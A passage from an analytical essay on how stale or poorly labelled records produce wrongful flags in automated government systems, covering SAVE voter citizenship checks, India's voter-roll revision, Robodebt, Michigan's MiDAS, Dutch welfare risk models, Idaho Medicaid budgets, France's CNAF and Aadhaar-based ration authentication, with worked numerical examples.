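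Denton County has the same problem on a smaller scale. It got a clear answer for only 26 of the 84 people flagged, and 12 of those 26 had been flagged wrongly. That is 46% of the resolved cases and 14% of all the flags. The true error rate could be anywhere from 14% to 83%, depending on the other 58 people. The county's elections administrator removed everyone who had not provided proof by the deadline, as the state had instructed, although he suspected that some were eligible.

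Missouri's results are clearer evidence of stale data, because the list shrank when SAVE got access to newer records. The state had checked only about 6,000 voters whom it already had some reason to doubt. It then told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting while it verified the results. The second person on Boone County's list was a man whom the county clerk's staff had helped register at his naturalisation ceremony. A federal official later explained that DHS had obtained passport data between two searches, which gave more recent information on some people born abroad. After the corrections, Boone County's list fell by 55% and St. Louis County's by 81%. Passport data does not help naturalised citizens who never applied for a passport.

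### Travis County's 97 flags

SAVE flagged 97 voters in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, and reports have treated 11, 26 or 65 of them as citizens flagged in error. All three numbers come from the county, which explained them in a court filing, *Brief of Travis County Tax Assessor-Collector, Celia Israel; the Travis County Clerk* (Israel and Limon-Mercado, 2026).

- Twenty-six people had registered to vote at a DPS office. The county took this to mean that they had shown proof of citizenship there. Democracy Docket's *Trump’s Voter Citizenship Database Is ‘Flawed’ and Could Lead to Disenfranchisement* reported this share as about 25%.
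- Another 39 had registered elsewhere but had driving licence numbers on file, which brings the total to 65. The county reasoned that the state had already compared their records with DPS's database.
- Eleven had definitely given DPS proof of citizenship, according to data the state sent the county in December 2025.

At least 11% of Travis County's flags were wrong, counting only confirmed errors. A licence number does not prove citizenship, since DPS also issues licences to foreigners with a visa or green card. Registering at a DPS office is better evidence of citizenship, but clerks elsewhere in Texas heard from voters who had misunderstood the eligibility questions when they got a licence. The higher figures count people the state could easily have checked before it sent out the list.

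### Utah's review

Utah checked its own records first. The *Utah Voter Registration Citizenship Review* (Utah Lieutenant Governor's Office, 2026) covers all 2,069,640 active and inactive voters as of September 2025.

| Step | Records checked | Confirmed as citizens |
|---|---|---|
| State driving licence data | 2,069,640 | 1,995,829 |
| SAVE | 71,256 | 62,339 |
| Review by staff | 10,718 | 5,659 |

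Staff reviewed the voters whom neither database had confirmed, including about 2,500 with missing or badly formatted Social Security digits. They rechecked licence data, looked for typing errors and read the original registration forms. More than half of these voters turned out to be citizens. Staff found 27 confirmed non-citizens and 25 likely ones, and could not determine the status of 5,007 people.

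For most of the 5,007 people, the record was probably missing rather than out of date. SAVE had no match for 5,001 of them, and 2,936 had given the United States as their place of birth. About 2,000 were on old records that predated the requirement for a licence or Social Security number. The consequence is similar to that of an outdated record. Unless they prove their citizenship, they can vote only in federal races.

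The office concluded that licence data and SAVE could reliably show that someone is a citizen, but not that someone isn't. This is because an entry that lists someone as a foreigner becomes wrong on the day that person naturalises, while citizen entries rarely go out of date.

Texas officials found the same weakness in their own records. In 2019 the state flagged about 95,000 voters, mainly from driving licence data, and had to abandon the effort when many proved to be naturalised citizens. In April 2026 the Texas secretary of state, Jane Nelson, wrote to federal officials with concerns about SAVE. She acknowledged that licence records also sometimes gave the wrong current status, according to Votebeat's *Texas secretary of state raised concerns about the federal tool* (2026). If a person has updated neither record, checking one against the other will not reveal the change.

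### What the 98% accuracy figure measures

In spring 2026 US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the branch of DHS that runs SAVE, reported an accuracy rate of 98% for 2025 to Congress, down from 99% the year before. It also lowered its target from 99% to 97%. The Washington Times (2026) explains that these figures measure how often employees reached the right answer in manual checks. They leave out the automated search that settles most cases.

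The figure cannot be the accuracy of all SAVE's voter searches. States had run about 60 million searches by then, and 2% of that is 1.2 million, but as of March the system had flagged only a little over 25,000 voters as potential non-citizens.

It also does not mean that 98% of flags are right, because staff who mostly check citizens can have a high accuracy rate and still be wrong about many of the people they flag.

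According to USCIS, the most common errors in manual checks involve two groups. One is people born abroad who were citizens at birth but never got an official record of it. The other is people who came as children with green cards and became citizens automatically through a parent. Someone in the second group may have an out-of-date record without having applied for citizenship or attended a ceremony.

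### The case for SAVE

Most states ask people registering to vote to swear that they are citizens but do not ask for proof. Before 2025, election officials had no practical way to check this against federal records, and many had wanted one. SAVE is good at confirming citizenship. Of the voters it had checked by late August 2025, ProPublica reports, it identified 96.3% as citizens, 0.04% as non-citizens and 0.5% as dead. For 3.1%, it could not find the person or needed more information. In Utah, it checked voters whose citizenship the state's licence data had failed to confirm, and it confirmed 87% of them, so they did not have to find a birth certificate.

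Some flags were also right. Denton County found that election workers had registered 14 people on its list even though they had stated on their forms that they were not citizens. Of Utah's 27 confirmed non-citizens, 13 had voted. SAVE listed 21 of the 27 as having some kind of immigration status and had no match for the other six. However, 14 of the 27 had ticked "No" on the citizenship question, so clerks could have caught those 14 by reading the forms.

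Several people who know about SAVE's errors still defend it. Nelson questioned its accuracy in a letter but also called it "a critically important data set". Christina Adkins, Texas's elections director, told counties that most of SAVE's data agreed with DPS's. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, a group that supports such checks, regards 98% as pretty good for a government programme.

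Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, acknowledges that it cannot always find the latest status of people born abroad. He argues that SAVE only supplies information and that states decide how to use it. This would be a good answer if a flag only led to further checks, but Missouri suspended voters before checking, and Texas let counties cancel registrations when a letter went unanswered. By March 2026, DHS had also referred more than 20,000 flagged names to its own investigators, because falsely claiming citizenship to register is a crime. A naturalised citizen with an outdated Social Security entry could therefore become a suspect without having done anything wrong.

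### Nevada's 15,903 names

In the Nevada dispute, DHS took the state's publicly available voter file and looked for the same people in immigration records. The state did not upload its voter roll to SAVE.

In July 2026 the secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, wrote to Nevada's top election official that "as many as 15,903" non-citizens might be registered there. He stated that 8,576 of them matched a non-citizen on name, date of birth, address and Social Security number (Mullin, 2026). Federal officials describing the method to Nevada in an August call mentioned names, dates of birth, addresses and phone numbers. Joffe-Block and Parks obtained a recording of that call, in which an official called the original number "the ceiling" (*DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated*, 2026).

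The next day DHS sent Nevada a list of 185 voters it was confident were non-citizens, 1.2% of the original number. According to The Nevada Independent's *Trump admin quietly walks back claim of 16K noncitizens voting in Nevada*, DHS said the 185 did not replace the earlier estimate and that it was still reviewing more than 14,000 names.

False matches could inflate a list of suspected noncitizen voters, and so could correct matches to immigration files that predate a voter's naturalisation. Every naturalised citizen has an immigration history, so unless the file is up to date, even a perfect match on name, birth date and address shows only that the voter was once a noncitizen.

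Nobody has established that all 185 were citizens. Nevada's lawyers wrote to DHS on 23 September that "our records indicate that they were citizens." State officials had looked at the voters' registration records, including the type of identification each had used, and found no evidence that any of them was a non-citizen. But DHS had sent only voter ID numbers, without names or dates of birth. Neugeboren (2026) explains in *185 noncitizen voters flagged by Trump admin in Nevada are likely citizens* that voters in different counties can have the same number because Nevada recently merged its county systems. The state may therefore have checked the wrong people. The dispute was over whether one set of records matched the right voters, and the state's own check may have had the same problem.

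Large numbers of non-citizens occasionally get onto voter rolls. Neugeboren notes that New Jersey removed 6,600 in July 2026 after a software fault, and an initial investigation found that 400 had voted. But *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, a FactCheck.org article, cites research by the Center for Election Innovation & Research which found that claims of large numbers of non-citizens on the rolls shrink considerably once officials investigate them.

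### India's voter-roll revision

SAVE compares a current voter roll with individual entries that may be out of date, whereas India's Election Commission used an entire voter roll from about two decades earlier as its reference. The commission began a "special intensive revision" in the state of Bihar in June 2025 and extended it that autumn to twelve more states and territories with about 510 million voters. In this second phase, voters had to link themselves or a relative to the roll from the last such revision, mostly carried out between 2002 and 2004.

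Software then checked whether the claimed family links were plausible. In West Bengal, it reported a "logical discrepancy" in cases such as these:

- The father's name differed between the two rolls.
- The voter was less than 15 years younger than a parent.
- The voter was more than 50 years younger than a parent.
- The voter was less than 40 years younger than a grandparent.
- Six or more voters claimed a link to the same person.

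These rules check whether two rolls agree and whether a family looks typical, not whether someone is an Indian citizen, so an error in either roll can raise a flag. If the 2002 roll listed a mother as ten years younger than she was, her son could receive a notice even though his own entry was correct. The economist Amartya Sen, a Nobel laureate in his nineties, received one because the age gap between him and a parent appeared impossible.

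Digitisation added errors of its own. The old rolls in West Bengal were in Bengali, and officials used software to turn scanned pages into searchable text. A Bengali name has several reasonable spellings in English, so "Mohammad" in one roll could be "Md." or "Muhammad" in the other. In January 2026 the state's chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, complained that the process was producing false mismatches. The method could even penalise voters who had corrected a misspelled surname since 2002, because the corrected name would match the old roll less well than the misspelling.

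The Election Commission argued that the rolls badly needed an intensive revision after two decades of deaths, migration and duplicate registrations. It also pointed to family links that were hard to believe, including a few people whom more than 100 voters had named as a parent. Such cases deserve a check, and flagged voters were entitled to a hearing before removal. But a rule that flags false family links will also flag many voters with large families or misprinted ages.

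In West Bengal, the draft roll of December 2025 had about 70.8 million names. The following month, India's Supreme Court put the number of voters flagged for logical discrepancies at about 12.5 million, or 18%. The court ordered the commission to publish their names, and in February it assigned judges to decide the cases that officials had not resolved. About six million voters were still waiting for a decision when the commission published its roll at the end of February. By early April, the judges had ruled on nearly all of them, keeping about 3.3 million on the roll and removing about 2.7 million.

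So the judges found more than half of the voters in these unresolved cases eligible. A citizen who could not produce the right papers could also lose a case, so the other 2.7 million were not necessarily foreigners or impostors.

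## What do welfare algorithms show?

A benefits agency can wrongly accuse people even when its records are accurate and up to date. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported to the benefits office with what their employers had reported to the tax office, and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people based on the results. This comparison could produce a false debt even when both figures were correct.

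### Robodebt: a yearly figure for a fortnightly benefit

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Employers reported each person's total earnings to the tax office, either for the whole year or for a period they entered. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by spreading that total evenly over the fortnights in that period.

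Suppose Sam earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and then lost his job. He claimed Newstart, the main unemployment benefit at the time, for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully declared no earnings. His employer correctly reported that he earned A$26,000 for the year. Averaging that total over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights.

YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017) gives the rates for that year. A single adult without children got A$538.80 a fortnight and could earn A$104 before losing any of it. The benefit then fell by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings up to A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. On earnings of A$1,000, the reduction is

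0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = A$522.60

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's true earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | None claimed | A$538.80 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$16.20 |

Sam owes nothing, but the system calculates that he was overpaid A$522.60 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$6,793.80. The department often added a 10% penalty, which would bring the debt to about A$7,473.

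Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If someone on Newstart earned A$2,600 in one fortnight and declared none of it, she was not entitled to that fortnight's A$538.80. Averaged over the year, her earnings are A$100 a fortnight, which is below the A$104 limit, so the calculation shows no debt.

The method works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but few benefit recipients do. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. He reports in Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5% of those on Newstart and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Most of the others had fortnights in which their income differed from their average by more than A$200.

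Many people also claimed for only part of the year. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for six months, then left to study and claimed a student benefit. The department averaged her wages over all twelve months, including the months when she was studying.

### Why so few people could correct the figure

The department had matched its files with tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year, staff picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases, checked the file and contacted the person. If the difference remained unexplained, they asked the employer for details of each payment. The yearly total was a reasonable lead when used this way, since people with irregular work make mistakes when they declare their income.

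Robodebt treated the total as evidence of a debt and left the recipient to disprove it. The royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how difficult that was. The department asked for details of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters to push people towards the website.

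In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients contacted the department, and some of the others had probably moved since it last recorded their address. If a recipient didn't reply, the system averaged their income. It could also average the income of people who did reply, because the website asked them to confirm the employer's total. Someone in Sam's position would have confirmed that he earned A$26,000 that year, without being warned how the department would use the answer.

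The department nevertheless went from testing the scheme on about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The software made a second error in some of their calculations, counting wages twice because it did not recognise two versions of an employer's name as the same firm.

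Officials defended averaging as a last resort for people who had declined a chance to give better information. This would be more persuasive if most people had received and understood the letter. Averaging also assumes that a person's earnings were steady, and a failure to reply isn't evidence of that.

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined the scheme's rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information available. By that standard Sam's debt is accurate too, because it was calculated correctly from his employer's total. Only his fortnightly payslips could show that the amount is wrong.

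### What the royal commission and the courts decided

The commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. An appeals tribunal later set aside some debts based on averaging. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income.

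The Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, advised against the practice in September 2019, and ministers abandoned it that November. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, declared such debts invalid where the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person earned a constant amount. Under the ruling, agencies can still use tax data if they have some further reason to believe the fortnightly figure.

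By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money. The latest settlement has a category for those whose debt, recalculated from better evidence, was at least as large as what the government had recovered. Nobody knows how many of the real debts were too small to be worth collecting.

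The government refunded the money and paid a further A$112 million under a settlement in 2021. Documents released by the royal commission then gave victims grounds to argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. This led to a new settlement, which Beach (2026) approved in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It is worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs.

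About 125,000 people have registered for a share. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which may pay much more but requires evidence of what they lost. If the debts contributed to a person's death, close relatives can claim for psychiatric illness. According to estimates in the judgment, all fixed payments will go out by February 2027 and the rest by the end of July 2028. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gave an earlier date, before the end of 2026. In September 2026, Parliament passed a law to keep the money from affecting victims' taxes and benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

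Ministers expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including releasing the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Doing so might well have exposed Robodebt's flaw, since anyone familiar with casual work could have spotted the problem with dividing annual income by 26.

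### MiDAS: a mismatch treated as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar calculation, but used it to accuse people of fraud. Its computer system, MiDAS, made such decisions on its own between October 2013 and August 2015. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules:

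1. MiDAS compared a person's claim with the employer's records and flagged any discrepancy. It also spread a person's earnings in a quarter evenly over the weeks.
2. It sent a flagged person a multiple-choice questionnaire, which asked, for example, whether they had intentionally given false information.
3. Certain answers led automatically to a finding of fraud. So could failing to reply within 10 days, or 14 days for people who dealt with the agency by post.

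Suppose a woman earned US$5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other nine weeks. She correctly reported no earnings in those nine weeks. MiDAS would average her earnings over the whole quarter, attribute US$400 to each week, and treat all nine reports as false.

The claimants who sued alleged that MiDAS did not check whether a mismatch came from an employer's mistake or an honest disagreement, according to a 2019 federal appeals court opinion (available from vLex). Many people also never saw the accusation because the agency had sent it to an old address.

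A mismatch is weak evidence of fraud even when the calculation is sound. A fraud finding is correct only if the claimant was overpaid and meant to deceive the agency. If half of all mismatches involved a real overpayment, and three in ten of those overpayments were deliberate, only 15% of mismatches would be fraud. Employers' wage records might help establish whether a claimant was overpaid, but they contain nothing about what the claimant intended.

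The true figure seems to have been about that low. The state reviewed its old findings in stages, so people cite several different error rates.

| Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|
| Early review of some of the 53,633 flagged cases (2016) | 93% |
| All 40,195 unappealed cases decided by computer (2017) | 85% |
| 14,454 cases with some staff involvement (partial count, May 2017) | 47.5% |

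The 93% comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and is still the figure people usually quote. University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), for example, gives it as the system's error rate. The later 85%, reported by Michigan Public (2017), is a better estimate because it covers the whole group. It implies a precision of 15% and about 34,000 wrong findings.

Both percentages cover only people MiDAS had accused, so they don't measure how much fraud it missed or how it treated claims in general. Reviewers checked whether the state had overpaid each person and, if so, whether that person had tried to commit fraud. The state may therefore have overpaid some of the people whose fraud findings it reversed.

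Involving staff helped, but nearly half of the fraud findings they were involved in were wrong too. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that averaged quarterly wages played a part in 72% of these reversals. An official who sees an average wage of US$400 a week on the screen and a claimant's report of zero has reason to suspect the claimant, and needs the weekly payroll to see that the report was true.

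The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. Two years later, Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) announced refunds of more than US$20.8 million. In October 2022, the state agreed to pay another US$20 million to settle a separate lawsuit over the harm the accusations had caused (State of Michigan, 2023). A judge gave final approval 15 months later, as Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reported, by which time the claimants had waited almost nine years.

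### Rotterdam: past investigations as labels

Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules that a person could read and object to, but Rotterdam used machine learning, which made the mistakes in its records harder to find. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city ranked about 30,000 people on social assistance by their risk of breaking benefit rules, and used the ranking to help decide whom to investigate. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained the model and its training data, and published their analysis in 2023.

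The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations. It used 315 pieces of information about each person, such as age, sex, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' notes. The label recorded whether the investigation had found a breach of the rules.

The dataset covered only people the city had already decided to investigate, so the model had the same selective-labels problem as the child-protection models.

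Another weakness of Rotterdam's label was that it did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. Suppose the city investigates 100 fluent Dutch speakers and 100 people who are not fluent, and finds 10 frauds in each group. The forms are in Dutch, so it also finds honest mistakes by 5 of the fluent speakers and 20 of the others.

| Per 100 people investigated | Fluent in Dutch | Not fluent |
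|---|---|---|
| Deliberate fraud | 10 | 10 |
| Honest mistake | 5 | 20 |
| Labelled as a breach | 15 | 30 |

A model trained on the combined label rates people with poor Dutch as twice as risky. This is correct as a prediction of who will have an error on a form. It would be useful to an office offering help with the forms, but Rotterdam used the scores to choose people for investigation, which could involve probing questions about their finances and private lives.

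Rotterdam's own audit office warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year.

### The Dutch tax authority: suspicion as a record

The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefit, kept a list, known as FSV, of people it suspected of fraud. It eventually held about 270,000 people. An entry could start from a tip or an unusual deduction on a tax return, and officials often had not established that the person had done anything wrong. Other staff could still consult the list, and an entry could lead the authority to check someone more closely or refuse them a plan to pay off a debt in instalments.

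The entry accurately recorded that somebody had been suspicious, but officials used it as a record of fraud. People did not know they were on the list, so they could not object. The authority shut down the list in February 2020, and the Dutch data protection regulator fined the authority €3.7 million in 2022. The regulator found that staff had been told to judge fraud risk partly by people's nationality and appearance.

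The childcare benefits scandal combined this kind of suspicion with harsh rules. Parents who could not prove part of their childcare costs could lose the benefit for the entire year. For example, a mother who had received €10,000 and had no receipt for a €300 contribution might have had to repay all €10,000. In the case that first drew attention to the problem, the authority suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it, treating them as suspects too.

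From 2013 the authority also used a model trained on past applications labelled correct or incorrect. It selected high-risk applications for officials to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The regulator later ruled this discriminatory.

If officials had examined some families more strictly than others, the model would have learned that too. The all-or-nothing rule then made each mistake far more expensive. With a milder rule, the mother in the example would have owed €300, and a poor model would have done much less damage.

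Tens of thousands of parents were eventually recognised as victims. A parliamentary committee described their treatment as an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the Dutch government resigned the following month. The model was only part of the cause, since officials, judges and members of parliament had supported or tolerated the strict rules for years.

### Idaho: records too poor to learn from

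In Idaho the problem was more basic, because most of the records were unusable. The state's Medicaid programme, which pays for health and care services for people on low incomes, used a formula to set yearly budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the ACLU's Idaho branch sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state at first refused to reveal the formula, arguing it was a trade secret.

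The formula turned out to be a spreadsheet based on what similar people's care had cost. Its developers had thrown out about two-thirds of the historical records because of missing information, typing errors and entries that made no sense.

Discarding bad records is sensible if the errors are random. If errors are more common among people with complex needs, the remaining records will understate what care costs. Suppose half of 3,000 people have simple needs, which cost US$30,000 a year to meet, and half have complex needs, which cost US$70,000. The true average is US$50,000. If the 1,000 usable records include 800 simple cases and 200 complex ones, their average is US$38,000. Budgets based on those records will be too low, even though the records contain no false figures.

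In 2016 federal judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the formula violated participants' constitutional right to due process because it produced arbitrary results for many of them. He ordered the state to fix the formula and test it regularly. Most court cases about automated decisions concern whether people received a proper explanation or hearing. This one also concerned the quality of the data, and Idaho could not have satisfied the court just by writing clearer letters.

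### Amsterdam: a careful attempt

Amsterdam knew about Rotterdam and the childcare scandal when it designed Smart Check, a model for identifying new social assistance applications that deserved a closer look. The city wanted to check these applications before it paid anyone, so that fewer people would later face debts. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* followed the project and published a detailed account in 2025.

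The developers took many of the precautions that critics recommend. They used only 15 characteristics and left out nationality, sex and age. They chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score. They consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients, which opposed the project. They also tested for bias before using the model on real applicants.

But the labels still came from about 3,400 earlier investigations. In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, even though nationality was not an input. In response, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

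A standard form of reweighting gives each case in group g with label y the weight

w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

where P is the share of cases in the data. Suppose that 180 of 600 Dutch applicants (30%) and 200 of 400 other applicants (50%) have the label "worth investigating", or 38% overall. Each labelled Dutch case then counts as about 1.27 cases, and each labelled case in the other group as 0.76. After weighting, the rate is 38% in both groups.

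This removes the link between nationality and the label, whatever caused it. The change may make the labels more accurate if investigators had been unfairly strict with foreigners, but it makes them less accurate if the groups really did differ. The formula uses only the recorded labels, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

Reweighting reduced the bias in the tests. But when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, the bias returned, this time with Dutch citizens and women more likely to be wrongly flagged. The number of wrong flags in each group must have been fairly small, so chance may explain part of the change. The model also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was no better at finding those whose applications had problems.

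Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023 after spending roughly €500,000. The pilot suggests that careful design cannot make up for a few thousand doubtful labels. Some critics took it as proof that nobody can build a fair welfare model, but one pilot cannot establish that. The city deserves credit for running a trial that could fail and for acting on the result.

### France: learning from random checks

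France's family benefits agency, CNAF, avoided one of the problems in the Dutch data by building its risk model from several thousand households it had selected at random and investigated. Families whom nobody suspected were therefore as likely to appear in the data as anyone else, so the labels did not depend on where inspectors had looked before.

CNAF has used such scores since around 2010. The households it pays include about half of the French population. Every month it gives each household a score from 0 to 1, and inspectors use the scores to choose whom to check. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of older versions and published its findings in 2023. Having a low income, being unemployed, receiving the minimum-income benefit and working while on a disability allowance all raised a household's score.

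These results may be accurate. The model predicts overpayments, and most overpayments are honest mistakes. Someone with three short-term jobs and a benefit that depends on quarterly income has many more chances to report a wrong figure than someone with a steady salary. A random sample will reflect that difference. The dispute is therefore about the target. CNAF can defend the model as a way to find errors, while its critics object that it sends inspectors mainly to poor people. La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations challenged the system in France's highest administrative court in 2024.

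Inspectors can still be wrong about randomly selected cases. If they misjudge complicated finances more often than simple ones, the model will learn their mistakes, as the fraud model in Denise's case did with recent movers.

Britain could use the same approach for the model that DWP was testing in late 2026 to select existing Universal Credit claims for review. The department already checks a random sample of claims each year to estimate how much it loses to fraud and error. Those checks would make better training labels than reviews of claims that staff found suspicious, but the sample is much smaller and contains few examples of rare kinds of fraud. DWP would also have to label fraud, claimants' mistakes and its own mistakes separately. Otherwise, a model built to find dishonest claimants could select people whom the department itself had paid incorrectly.

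## What do identity systems show?

A benefits office has to establish who someone is before it can look up what they earn. India does this with Aadhaar, a national database that began enrolling people in 2010. It holds each person's name, address, date of birth, photograph, fingerprints and iris scans under a single number. Access to subsidised food, pensions and many other benefits now depends on Aadhaar, so a mistake in it can stop a family from getting its rice.

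### From a person to a bag of rice

Indian law entitles about three-quarters of the rural population and half of the urban population to cheap grain, which they collect every month from local ration shops. Suppose a widow named Sunita lives alone in the eastern state of Jharkhand and is entitled to this grain. Getting the grain to her takes four steps.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
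|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | An operator records her details and fingerprints | The operator misspells her name |
| Matching | Officials attach her Aadhaar number to her ration card | They attach a stranger's number, or none |
| Authentication | A scanner in the shop compares her finger with the database | Her fingerprints have worn away, or the shop has no signal |
| Acting on the log | The state uses the shop's electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send | The log leaves out a sale or overstates one |

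Small failure rates add up along this chain. If enrolment works for 98% of people, matching for 97% of those enrolled and authentication for 95% of those matched, then about 90% of people (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95) get their grain. About one person in ten does not, although no step fails more than 5% of the time.

*Authenticating Welfare Efficiency* (Mudliar, 2026) describes how fingerprint authentication works in rural Rajasthan. Any member of a household can authenticate for all of them. If each person's fingerprint failed independently one time in ten, a family of four would be turned away only once in 10,000 visits, but Sunita would be turned away once in ten. After three failures, a customer may have to wait several hours or a day before trying again. The dealer can instead send a code to the phone number registered with Aadhaar, but many poor families share one phone, which the main earner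 usually takes to work.

Farm work wears down fingerprints, so some families send their children to the shop to authenticate instead. Official data that Mudliar obtained show that children from households below the poverty line did a disproportionate share of the authentications, often on school days. Her fieldwork shows how the system fails, but measuring how many people lose food because of it takes a different kind of study.

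### The Jharkhand trial

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025). The researchers worked with Jharkhand's government, which introduced fingerprint checks in 87 randomly chosen subdistricts and delayed them in another 45. The trial covered areas with about 15 million people. The researchers asked households how much food they had received and compared the answers with how much the state had sent to the shops. The difference is leakage, most of which dealers presumably sold privately.

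The fingerprint checks alone did not measurably reduce leakage. They raised the average household's cost of collecting its rations by about 17%. The 23% of households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less food.

Leakage may have stayed the same because a fingerprint proves that a customer came to the shop, but not how much grain she received. A dealer who owes Sunita five kilograms can scan her finger, record a sale of five kilograms and hand her four. Authentication does prevent him from claiming grain for people who do not exist.

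In July 2017 the state began a second reform, called reconciliation. It used the electronic sales records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and cut the next delivery by that amount. Suppose a shop had received 10,000 kilograms since it got its machine and had recorded sales of 9,000. The state would assume 1,000 kilograms were left, so if the shop normally got 1,000 a month, it would get nothing.

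But the storeroom might be empty. The dealer could have sold the missing grain on the black market months earlier, or honestly handed it to customers while the machine was offline. Either way, the dealer had no grain to give Sunita that month. The state had treated the sales log as ground truth about the dealer's stock, and customers got less grain as a result.

Leakage fell substantially during reconciliation, but so did the amount of food people received. Of every 100 rupees the state cut from its spending on grain, 22 to 34 came out of legitimate beneficiaries' rations and the rest out of leakage. At some point during the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits.

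These later results are less certain than the trial's because reconciliation began in both groups of subdistricts at the same time. The researchers had to compare deliveries and rations before and after it started, with no unaffected shops as a control group.

*Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors, disputes how the researchers summarised their findings. It calls the reform "pain without gain" and argues that the short-lived reconciliation does not alter that diagnosis. The phrase is right about the fingerprint checks, which caused losses and had no measurable effect on corruption. It goes too far for the reforms as a whole, since reconciliation did reduce leakage. However, the state suspended reconciliation after a few months, too soon to show whether dealers would have found other ways to steal.

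Muralidharan and colleagues attribute most of the harm to how the state managed the change. For example, it could have counted the grain in each shop first, or started every shop's balance at zero. That would have let some dealers keep the proceeds of earlier theft, but their customers would have received their grain.

### When identity checks worked better

The same economists had already studied a more successful system. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) tested biometric payment cards in Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India, by randomising the order in which 157 subdistricts with 19 million people received them. The government used the cards to pay pensions and the wages of workers in a public employment programme. Wage payments became faster, more predictable and less corrupt, and people did not lose access to the programme.

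The state had introduced the cards only partially, and officials could still pay people who didn't have one. Leakage fell even though this left a loophole for fraud. The comparison with Jharkhand suggests that a way to pay people whose identity check fails may matter more than the scanner's accuracy. The comparison is limited, because the two programmes differed in other ways, and a dealer can short-change a customer more easily in grain than in cash. In a later review of their research by Muralidharan and colleagues, the first of their five recommendations was to build in safeguards.

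Supporters of Aadhaar also emphasise the money saved by removing "ghosts", beneficiaries who don't exist. The India Forum's *Datafication and the Erosion of Citizenship Rights* quotes Nandan Nilekani, who led Aadhaar's creation, as saying in 2017 that every welfare scheme had "lots of ghost and duplicate beneficiaries." But cancelling a real family's ration card saves as much as cancelling a ghost's, so the total saved doesn't show whether the cancellations were right. India's Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution told parliament that it has no data on how many ration cards states have cancelled because of electronic identity checks, so it cannot work out how much of any saving came from removing ghosts.

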